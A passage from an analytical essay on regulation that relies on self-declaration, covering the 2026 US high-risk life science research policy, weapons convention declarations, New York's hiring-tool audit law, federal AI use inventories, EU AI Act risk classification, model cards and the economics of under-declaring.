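The executive order promised new rules within a few months, but Reason noted that the deadlines passed without any. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that the White House released it eight days later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and sends "potential" cases to outside review.

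For the microbiologist, the process has four steps:

1. Before applying for a grant, she decides whether her project meets either definition and attests to this in writing.
2. Her university certifies that the application is truthful and attests that her judgement is correct. If she thinks the project may qualify, she and a university committee of at least five experts also analyse its risks and benefits.
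3. The funding agency reviews the attestations for all proposals that it is considering, and looks for risky projects that the investigator and the university missed.
4. The new review body examines the potential cases and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. The agency then decides.

The investigator's main difficulty is telling the two categories apart. Research is dangerous, and banned, if it has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the listed outcomes and could do serious harm to society. It is merely potentially dangerous if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The policy doesn't attach numbers to any of these phrases. If the microbiologist puts the chance of creating a more resistant strain at 3%, she could defend calling the research dangerous, potentially dangerous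 or neither, which would lead to a ban, a long review or no review.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a web page from the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces "complex and subjective" ones. Many scientists disagree that it is clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. The critics seem right to me. The policy replaces a list of agents with a judgement about risk, which closes the gaps in the list but makes the first decision much more subjective.

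The U.S. Government policy sets the same maximum penalty for dishonest investigators and mistaken ones. A scientist who deliberately signs a false attestation can lose her funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and so can one who fails to recognise and report dangerous research that she had not anticipated. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider that honestly misclassified its system can usually avoid a fine by correcting the mistake in time. Severe penalties for honest error could push cautious investigators to declare more research than they need to, although they would then face months of review.

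The policy gives insiders a reason to report false attestations. Grant recipients must confirm that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions for the purposes of the False Claims Act. Drug company employees used the same law to sue over off-label promotion. A laboratory technician who knew an attestation was false might be able to sue and keep a share of what the government recovered.

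The rules also cover some research that the government doesn't fund. A university that takes federal life sciences money must report once a year any potentially dangerous work paid for from other sources, so Boston University's argument about who paid would now be weaker. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the policy. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is not prohibited unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. If someone then plans to make the agent in a laboratory, the policy applies.

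Much of this had not been put into practice by the end of 2026. The review body was due within 90 days and the agencies' guidance within 120, and both deadlines had passed by the end of November. NIH appears not to have issued its guidance by early December. It said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects flagged in 2025 would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. Their investigators may therefore have waited more than a year without learning whether their research meets the government's definition of dangerous. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH also proposes broader safety rules that would cover all biohazards and strengthen the role of universities' biosafety committees.

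### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

No published study appears to have compared investigators' judgements with those of a committee that independently reviewed the same projects. Committees mostly examine projects that somebody has already flagged. They can find out how many of the flags were unnecessary, but they learn nothing about the projects that investigators wrongly judged harmless, which matter most for safety.

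There is also no agreed answer to check investigators' judgements against. An engineer can settle a dispute about a thermal camera by measuring it, but a microbiologist has to judge what an experiment might produce and what other people might do with the result. If nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show whether she was right about the risk or lucky. Repeated changes to the definition of dual-use research make checking harder still, because a project that an investigator correctly left unreported in 2016 might have required a report in 2026.

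The 2026 policy could produce the first useful figure. It allows the review body to audit a random sample of up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which investigators declare their projects harmless. Because the sample would be random, the results would be representative of all such projects, unlike those of the British inspections of exporters. But the policy sets no minimum sample size and doesn't require the body to publish its findings.

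Even a well-run audit would measure how often reviewers disagree with investigators, which is not quite the same as how often investigators are wrong. To separate the two, auditors could give some projects to two panels, neither of which knew the other's answer. If the panels disagreed with each other on 10% of projects and with the investigators on 12%, most of the investigators' apparent errors would reflect the vagueness of the definition. If the panels almost always agreed with each other, their disagreements with investigators would more likely reflect the investigators' mistakes. The same test would suit AI developers' classifications, since people can also reasonably disagree about what belongs in the high-risk category.

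### What universities disclosed about their exports

Biologists also have to classify their materials when they send a sample to a colleague abroad, because the Commerce Control List covers some microorganisms and toxins. This is closer to using the old list of fifteen agents, since they only have to check whether the sample matches an entry.

University staff still make mistakes about export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) summarised ten years of voluntary disclosures in which universities reported their own possible violations. At least a dozen disclosures involved unauthorised exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, often in small quantities. The bureau attributes much of this to ignorance of the rules for small samples, and confusion over classification often contributed. At least nine other disclosures involved exports to organisations on the Entity List,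 including some shipments of genetic material. These exports usually resulted from confusion about the restrictions or poor screening.

These explanations probably understate dishonesty, since a scientist who knowingly broke the rules is unlikely to volunteer it, and a university that comes forward would rather call the violation a misunderstanding. The count is also likely to be far too low. GAO listed 292 American universities that each spend more than $15 million a year on research. Even if a dozen biological or chemical disclosures each came from a different university on that list, only about 4% of the universities would have disclosed a violation in a decade. Either almost all the others shipped their samples correctly, or many of them never noticed their mistakes.

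The second explanation is plausible. When GAO visited nine universities for a report published in 2020, it found that seven had export policies and practices that generally met official guidelines. But some had gaps in training, risk assessment and internal audits, and a university that doesn't audit its shipments has little to disclose. University officials also complained that government guidance didn't cover problems specific to universities, such as where the exemption for fundamental research ends. The Defense Department acknowledged that some of its officials had interpreted that exemption inconsistently.

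The universities responded to their errors with training, better tracking of shipments and more compliance staff. These are sensible remedies for people who want to comply, but they would not stop someone from deliberately making a false declaration.

### The Soviet declarations

A government with a secret weapons programme has much more to protect than a scientist who might gain a grant by signing a false attestation, and it can order thousands of people to keep quiet.

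The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did real medical work. From 1987, the convention's members exchanged yearly declarations about their research facilities and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet declarations did not reveal the programme. The convention had no inspectors, and members had no right to visit one another's facilities.

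In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson went to the city with colleagues and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. In 1994 they reported that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, a pattern that contaminated meat is very unlikely to have produced.

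The most damaging evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts used his account to press for visits, and in 1991 they went to several sites, where their hosts gave civilian explanations for what they saw. Much of the equipment for growing microbes can be used to make either vaccines or weapons, so the visitors left suspicious but without a confession. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

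### Syria's amended declaration

Syria faced a much stricter system. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Members must declare their chemical weapons and production sites, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can check them. Syria declared a large stockpile, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

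The stockpile was real, so inspectors who checked only what Syria had declared would have found it broadly as described, but they would have missed what Syria had left out. From 2014, a special OPCW team compared the declaration with documents, interviews, site visits and chemical samples. The team found traces of undeclared agents and asked Syria to explain them. Over the following years, Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times, adding facilities and activities it had omitted.

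Corrections aren't proof of bad faith, and a regulator that punished every correction would discourage honest declarers from making them. But Syria's corrections tended to follow awkward questions from the inspectors, and its new explanations often raised more questions. Syria also admitted to more in every important correction, which suggests dishonesty more than confusion.

Evidence also came from outside the declaration. In 2017, when Syria was supposed to have given up its chemical weapons, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the government responsible. In 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but inspectors still couldn't establish how much remained undeclared. They began to get fuller answers only after the government fell in December 2024, when the new authorities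 let them into places missing from the old declaration.

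## What do the first AI rules based on self-declaration show?

New York City has the closest thing to a test of self-declaration for AI. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has regulated software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, and each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its software. Few employers have published the documents the law requires, but it is hard to tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

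### How New York employers decide whether the law applies

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law doesn't ban a tool that does badly in the audit.

Software counts as such a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three situations in which it does: the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached on other grounds. A manager who pastes two hundred CVs into an office assistant and interviews the top ten would probably meet the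 first test, while one who gives the ranking, the cover letter and a referee's opinion equal weight would meet none. Two employers can therefore run identical software but only one has to commission an audit, depending on how their recruiters treat its scores, which outsiders can't see.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports, a rate of 5%.

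Some of the 95% of employers with no report on their websites may not have broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool at all. It might use one and never have heard of the law, have decided that the law didn't apply, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or published them somewhere the students didn't look. Employers can also send notices by email, so the students would have missed some. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and researchers can't tell from outside which one applies, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count only the employers that show they comply.

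In a follow-up, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, emailed the employers on the team's behalf, and 26 answered. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, and employers that answer such emails may not be typical. But the replies suggest that much of the silence comes from employers deciding that the law doesn't cover them, and not just from ignorance of it. Another employer had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed its behaviour without producing any document a researcher could count.

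A few employers hedged about whether the law covered their tools. One published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Others told applicants that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt them from the law.

The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Each one reports an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat anything lower as a warning sign. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers are probably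 publishing good results and withholding bad ones, though the published audits alone can't prove it.

A longer search found more reports, but still few. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The paper contrasts this with an industry report that more than 98% of the same companies use applicant tracking software, which often ranks or filters candidates.

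The gap between 2% and 98% isn't a violation rate either, because some of that software only stores applications, some recruiters ignore its rankings, and some of the companies may not hire in New York. I doubt that so few large employers give real weight to a score, but that is a guess about how recruiters work, and the law produces no data that would test it.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

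Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. An official could find most of these by reading the documents carefully. DLA Piper notes that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

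The Comptroller counted 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, but one company can have several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. The department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every one of them had already accepted that the law applied. The exercise therefore measured how well the city checks employers that come forward, and it couldn't detect any that wrongly stay silent. British export inspections have the same limitation because inspectors mostly visit companies that already hold a licence.

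The comparison shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of compliance. Anyone who had seen only the department's review would have concluded that 31 of 32 companies were complying.

The number of complaints was just as uninformative, because even applicants who knew that an employer had used a hiring tool would have had trouble reporting it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline pretending to have a complaint about such a tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

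The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It may be right, but it had hardly any means of finding some. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power and rarely uses it.

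Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The alert includes algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. The law's first two years therefore show what happens when employers classify themselves and hardly anyone checks, and the results may differ under closer supervision.

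### When government agencies label their own systems

Public bodies report their own AI incompletely, even though they have less to gain from under-declaring than companies do, since they don't sell the software. New York City's agencies tell the city which AI tools they use, but the Comptroller found in 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary.

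The US federal government has done the same thing on a larger scale for several years, requiring most civilian agencies to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The early inventories were poor. GAO, the federal auditor, looked at twenty agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that only five had given comprehensive information about every use they listed. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided weren't AI.

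More recent reviews have found whole systems missing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on the tax agency, examined an internal inventory of 126 uses from June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the use would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. These are among the uses citizens would most want to know about, whether or not anyone meant to hide them. GAO recommended clarifying to staff that the inventory should include contracted and sensitive law enforcement systems, so it evidently thought some staff had misunderstood the rule.

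GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small business programmes, found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its AI uses. The agency skipped every inventory from 2021 to 2024 and published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. ExecutiveGov adds that officials believed they had nothing to report between 2021 and 2023. In 2024, a senator asked how the agency could have had nothing to report when it had publicly acknowledged using AI to look for fraud in its loan programmes.

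The agencies now report far more AI use cases. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 entries from 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, 105% more than the 1,757 reported for 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100, so the two outlets must have used different counts for that year.

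Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects it had previously left out. An audit comparing NASA's 2024 inventory with its engineers' actual work would have found hundreds of missing entries, although many of them may have been exempt under the rules as NASA then understood them.

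### The "high-impact" label

Each agency also decides which of its systems are "high-impact". The White House budget office, OMB, requires minimum safeguards for these, including testing before use, monitoring, and a chance for people to appeal decisions. OMB presumes that certain uses, such as medical devices and biometric identification, are high-impact, but the agency's own officials can decide that a particular system isn't.

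Agencies apply the label at very different rates. The shares below come from FedScoop's article on the whole inventory and from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, on the health department:

| Agency | Share of its AI uses that it labels high-impact |
|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Department of Justice | 36% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 23% |
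| All agencies | 12% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Under 1% (two uses out of nearly 450) |
| NASA | Under 1% (one use out of 425) |

Some of this variation reflects real differences. NASA says that most of its AI is still in research, and an agency that runs hospitals ought to have more high-impact systems than one that explores space. But the health department's figure is hard to explain this way, because the rules presume that uses with a significant effect on human health are high-impact. FedScoop notes that the published information doesn't show whether the department has misclassified anything.

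Individual entries are more useful than the percentages. In 2024 the department gave four systems the previous administration's equivalents of the "high-impact" label, but its 2025 inventory lists none of them as high-impact. One extracts information from border agency notices about the parents of children whom officials have separated from their families. The department now says the system is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and isn't a principal basis for decisions. Another handled reports about the safety of children released from the government's care. According to the 2024 entry, it would recommend which reports staff should deal with first. A similar 2025 entry lists only extracting data and checking whether forms are complete.

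The second change has at least two possible explanations. The department may have removed the prioritising function, in which case dropping the label could be right. Or it may have kept the function and removed the description of it. The inventory doesn't show which, and the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions.

A third case looks more doubtful. The department plans to have a generative AI system read scholarship essays from future nurses and "do the first cut at scoring", but doesn't list this use as even presumptively high-impact. A company that sold such a system to nursing schools in Europe would have some difficulty arguing that the system doesn't evaluate applicants.

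Agencies across the government listed 110 AI uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Many said the AI wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is very hard to judge, because the software usually informs a person who then decides. Her alternative test, whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, would be easier to apply, but it would also bring in many trivial uses, such as a spell-checker that an official runs on a decision letter.

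New York's "substantially assist" test and the EU exemption for systems that don't materially influence a decision have the same weakness, because the legal category depends on how much weight people give to a machine's output. Only the declarer is well placed to judge that, and even the declarer may not know, since recruiters and caseworkers don't record what swayed them.

The timing of some inventory changes adds to the suspicion. High-impact systems had to comply with the safeguards by early April 2026 or be switched off, and FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around then, in some cases by removing the high-impact label. An agency that removes the label just before the deadline may be avoiding the safeguards, or the deadline may have prompted it to consider the question properly for the first time. A reviewer would need the agency's written reasoning to tell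 the difference, but the published justifications are only a sentence or two long.

The inventories also have a gap for general-purpose software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use AI in ordinary commercial products without listing each use. They must list a use individually if they have determined that it is high-impact. So if an official pastes benefit applications into a commercial chatbot to sort them, that use appears in the inventory only if someone at the agency has already recognised it as high-impact.

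### Can companies apply the EU categories?

There are no comparable records for the EU's AI Act, because most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The available evidence comes from exercises and interviews.

In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, sorted about a hundred AI systems used by companies into the categories of the draft Act. Its analysts placed many of them easily but couldn't decide whether a large minority were high-risk. The analysts had studied the law and had time to think about it, so an ordinary software company would probably have been unsure more often, or would have felt sure and been wrong.

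The study is now mostly of historical interest. Lawmakers have since rewritten the list of uses and added the exemptions in Article 6(3), and the European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples. The guidelines should settle some of the cases that puzzled the analysts, but the exemptions require new judgements.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025 with companies of various sizes and civil society groups. Companies broadly supported the idea of sorting systems by risk but struggled to apply it, particularly when classifying high-risk systems and working out who in the supply chain is responsible for what. Themes from the discussions included the burden and uncertainty of classification, "calculated non-compliance", and positioning products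 to minimise regulatory exposure.

Interviews can show that these things happen, or at least that people in the industry talk about them, but not how often. The researchers chose participants for their range of viewpoints, not at random, and companies that want simpler rules have a reason to emphasise how confusing the current rules are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study.

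The appliedAI exercise has a different limitation because a single team did the sorting. It measured how often that team was unsure, but couldn't measure how often two competent people would confidently disagree. Such disagreement matters more for enforcement, because a provider that is sure of its answer won't ask for help. The two-panel check suggested for dual-use research would measure this fairly cheaply if each panel classified the same product descriptions. No large test of this kind on the final text of the Act appears to have been published.

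### What model cards leave out

Model cards are usually voluntary, so they show what developers disclose when no one requires it. In the best-known study, Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, and found that only 17% had a section on risks and limitations. The share was 39% among the hundred most downloaded models.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, repeated the exercise on a snapshot from July 2024, when the site hosted about 750,000 models, of which 450,000 had a card. About 64,000 of the cards (14%) reported any risks, and 96% of those had copied the text word for word from an original set of 2,672 cards. Fewer than one card in 150 therefore had a risk section written for that model.

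Copying a model card isn't always careless, because many models on the site are slight modifications of another model and often share its limitations. But people usually modify a model to make it do something new. If someone adapts a general language model to screen tenants and copies the original card, the warnings will cover the model's general faults but not its use in screening tenants.

These figures concern risks and limitations. Intended use is a separate part of a model card, and neither percentage measures how many developers fill it in or how accurately they do so. It seems reasonable to infer that developers who skip the risks also write little about uses. Many of the models are experiments by students and hobbyists that nobody will ever put into a product, so the figures for all cards probably make commercial documentation look worse than it is.

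Rao and colleagues built a tool that drafts risk reports from existing cards and records of real incidents, so they had some interest in showing that existing cards are bad. Still, their counts are simple and anybody could repeat them. They also cite research in which developers struggled to imagine specific uses of their own systems, which would make developers' declarations unreliable even if every developer tried hard.

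### Statements that change without notice

Old versions of a published statement can be hard to find. In New York, when a hiring tool needed its second annual audit, employers or auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

The largest AI developers do something similar with their safety frameworks, public documents that explain how a developer will test its models for catastrophic dangers and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks aren't declarations of intended use, but they raise the same question about commitment. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every version he could find from the twelve developers that had published one, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For each material change, he asked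 whether a reader would have learned about it from the developer's own account of the revision.

Readers often could not tell from the developer's account what had changed. On a strict test, which counts a change as silent even if the developer mentioned the general topic but not what had changed or in which direction, 64% of the material changes were silent. On a lenient test, which accepts such partial mentions, 30% were silent. Developers therefore mentioned about a third of the changes only partially. A careful reader would have known, for example, that something about outside testing was different, but not that the developer had promised less of it.

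Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Changes that weakened a commitment were also unannounced more often than changes that strengthened one, by 70% to 52% on the strict test. Developers could be hiding bad news, or staff could be announcing what they have added without thinking to list what they have dropped.

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with a changed one but kept the same address or version number. Anthropic does better than most in one respect, since it has published marked-up versions of its main framework for every revision from version 2.2 onwards. But it has withdrawn three earlier texts of its separate compliance framework, so readers can't check the published list of changes against the originals.

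The numbers depend on judgement, mostly a language model's. The model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the rows, including the ones most likely to be wrong. Three further runs by the model agreed well with one another, but no other person coded the documents independently. Zhu had also designed the test and expected to find silent changes. However, his corrections mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowers the lenient figure and leaves the strict one unchanged, so he doesn't seem to have pushed the results towards what he expected.

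New rules only partly address this. California requires large developers to publish a modified framework with a justification within thirty days of a material change. Zhu points out that a developer can fully explain why a document changed without listing the changes, and he proposes that the law require a full list. For declarations of intended use, a public archive of old versions would be at least as useful, because a customer or a court could look up what use the developer had declared when the product was bought.

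### What people actually do with chatbots

The closest AI equivalent of prescription records is a usage study, in which a developer sorts a large sample of real conversations by topic, usually with software so that staff don't have to read them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such studies.

OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer ChatGPT accounts found that most messages were unrelated to work, and that people mainly asked for practical guidance, information and help with writing. Only a small share of conversations were about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic reported the same year that a small share of conversations with its model Claude involved emotional support or personal advice, and that even fewer involved companionship.

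Surveys of people give a very different impression. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026).

These results can all be right, because the developers counted conversations or messages and Gallup counted people. If a hundred people each send a hundred messages, and 33 of them each use two of those messages for company, a third of the people have used AI as a companion but less than 1% of the messages were for that purpose. Gallup's respondents were also much younger than the average user, and some of them presumably used apps sold as companions, which the two developers' studies don't cover. A regulator should use the survey to judge how many people a use might affect, and the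 logs to judge how much of the computers' time it takes up.

None of this gives an off-label rate for AI. Calculating one requires knowing which uses the developer declared, and the makers of general assistants exclude almost nothing except the uses they prohibit. A student who asks ChatGPT for comfort after a break-up, for example, isn't departing from any declared purpose. Such broad declarations are accurate in a sense, but only because they predict almost nothing about how people will use the assistant.

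The categories in usage studies also don't match the legal ones. A manager's request to rank job applicants might be counted under "writing" or "information", and OpenAI's study of consumer accounts would exclude it if it came through a business account. The developers could search their logs specifically for hiring or credit scoring, but they chose the categories that interested them, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis with different ones.

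### Chatbots that aren't for medical use

Health is the clearest case of developers disclaiming a use that people make of their models anyway. Under American law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The disclaimer "This is not medical advice" therefore warns the user and also helps keep the product from being regulated as a medical device.

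The FDA revised two guidance documents in January 2026. One covers low-risk "general wellness" products, such as apps that encourage people to sleep and exercise more, which the agency mostly doesn't regulate. The other covers software that helps with clinical decisions. Some of that software is exempt from regulation, but only if it is for health professionals, who can check the reasons for a recommendation. Software that gives patients a diagnosis isn't exempt.

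A general chatbot fits neither document well. Its maker doesn't sell it for treating depression, yet it will discuss a user's depression for hours and suggest techniques that therapists use. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any, though people were already using general chatbots for mental health support.

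Woebot Health, the maker of a well-known therapy chatbot, had tried the regulated route but closed its app in mid-2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed this largely on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. This is only one case, and a young company can fail for many reasons. But Woebot's users could immediately switch to an assistant whose maker had declared no medical purpose and run no clinical trial.

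In January 2026, OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT that lets users connect their medical records. The company states that the section isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement doesn't settle the intended use under the FDA's rules, and a feature that reads test results is at least relevant evidence. But officials could reasonably disagree about whether explaining a test result to a patient counts as diagnosis.

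Users may also see fewer disclaimers. In 2025 Sharma and colleagues gave health questions and medical images to models released over the previous few years, and checked the answers for a warning that the model wasn't a doctor. These warnings had become rare in the newest models. The study measured the wording of answers, so it didn't show that anyone came to harm or trusted a model more as a result. But if a disclaimer appears only in the terms of service, a user with a health question probably won't see it, even though a regulator who looks for it will.

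## When does it pay to declare the wrong use?

Suppose the company with the CV tool could save €30,000 by describing it as a general summariser instead of as software for screening applicants. A company that cares only about money will compare that saving with the penalty it can expect. Under-declaring pays when

G > a × d × F

where G is the saving, a is the chance that an authority audits the product, d is the detection probability (the chance that an audit of a false declaration recognises it as false), and F is the penalty.

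If the authority audits 5% of products and its audits detect 70% of false declarations, it has a 3.5% chance of catching a company that lies. The penalty must then exceed €30,000 ÷ 0.035, or about €857,000, for an honest declaration to be cheaper. American officials made one post-shipment check for every 14,563 exports to China and Hong Kong. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed about €437 million, even if the checks detected every lie.

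These figures assume that authorities choose products at random. Targeting audits raises the chance that suspicious products are checked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products carry false declarations, and the authority has time for 50 audits. If tips and complaints lead it to 25 of the false ones, a dishonest company faces a 25% chance of an audit on average, and a penalty of about €171,000 is enough to deter it. Targeting does much less to deter a company that lies carefully and attracts no complaints, because its chance of an audit stays low.

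The authority's chance of catching a false declaration also grows over time. If it audits 5% of products every year, that chance reaches about 16% within five years, and the penalty needed to offset a one-off saving of €30,000 falls to about €184,000. This assumes that the audits are independent, but a description that fooled one auditor may well fool the next.

Under the AI Act, F can be close to zero for a provider with a plausible excuse for exempting its system, because it can usually avoid a fine by correcting the mistake in time. The worst likely outcome is that it does the required work late, so the provider benefits from under-declaring at almost any audit rate.

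### What the high-risk category costs

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated what the requirements would cost for an average high-risk system:

| Requirement | Estimated maximum cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Provider |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Provider, if it doesn't already follow good practice |
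| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | Customer |

The items add up to €29,277, so a saving of €30,000 is near the top of the official range. A company would save that much if it did not already test its products properly and also paid for its customers' oversight. For a company that already does such testing, the Commission expected costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or about 4% of an assumed development cost of €170,000. These figures are estimates of working time multiplied by wages, made before the Act existed.

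The largest disagreement is about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's cost study, estimates that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. The Commission left this out of its total. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought including it would be "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. This is more plausible for a medical device manufacturer than for a start-up with five programmers. The Commission has since proposed letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified version.

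The choice of estimate changes the penalty that deterrence requires:

| Saving from under-declaring | Penalty needed at 5% audits and 70% detection | Penalty needed at one audit in 14,563 and perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| €7,000 (company with good practice) | €200,000 | €102 million |
| €30,000 (assumed saving) | €857,000 | €437 million |
| €330,000 (expensive new quality system) | €9.4 million | €4.8 billion |

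The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that complying without harmonised technical standards would cost companies 34% more. The estimate comes from a survey in which about 40% of respondents gave no figure. The same document estimates that registering in the EU database costs about €100 per company. A company that decides its CV formatter only does preparatory work therefore avoids nearly all of the compliance costs, even if it registers the exemption as the law requires.

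Compliance costs may also be the smaller part of G, because a high-risk label can delay a launch or drive away customers. When Applied Materials persuaded itself that its Korean shipments needed no licence, it stood to lose sales of more than $100 million a year, and the cost of the paperwork was minor by comparison.

### Importers and lower tariffs

Nobody has data on what AI companies saved by declaring one category of use rather than another. Import duties offer a better test because the tariff schedule shows exactly how much an importer saves by declaring a product as something else.

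Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong. Without evasion or errors, the two should match. The gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax. Among the 1,663 products in their main sample, the gap was a further 3% to 5% larger if the tax on the most similar products was one point lower and the product's own tax was the same. Much of the missing trade had apparently been declared as similar products with lower taxes. Once Fisman and Wei allowed for this relabelling, they found no sign that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods.

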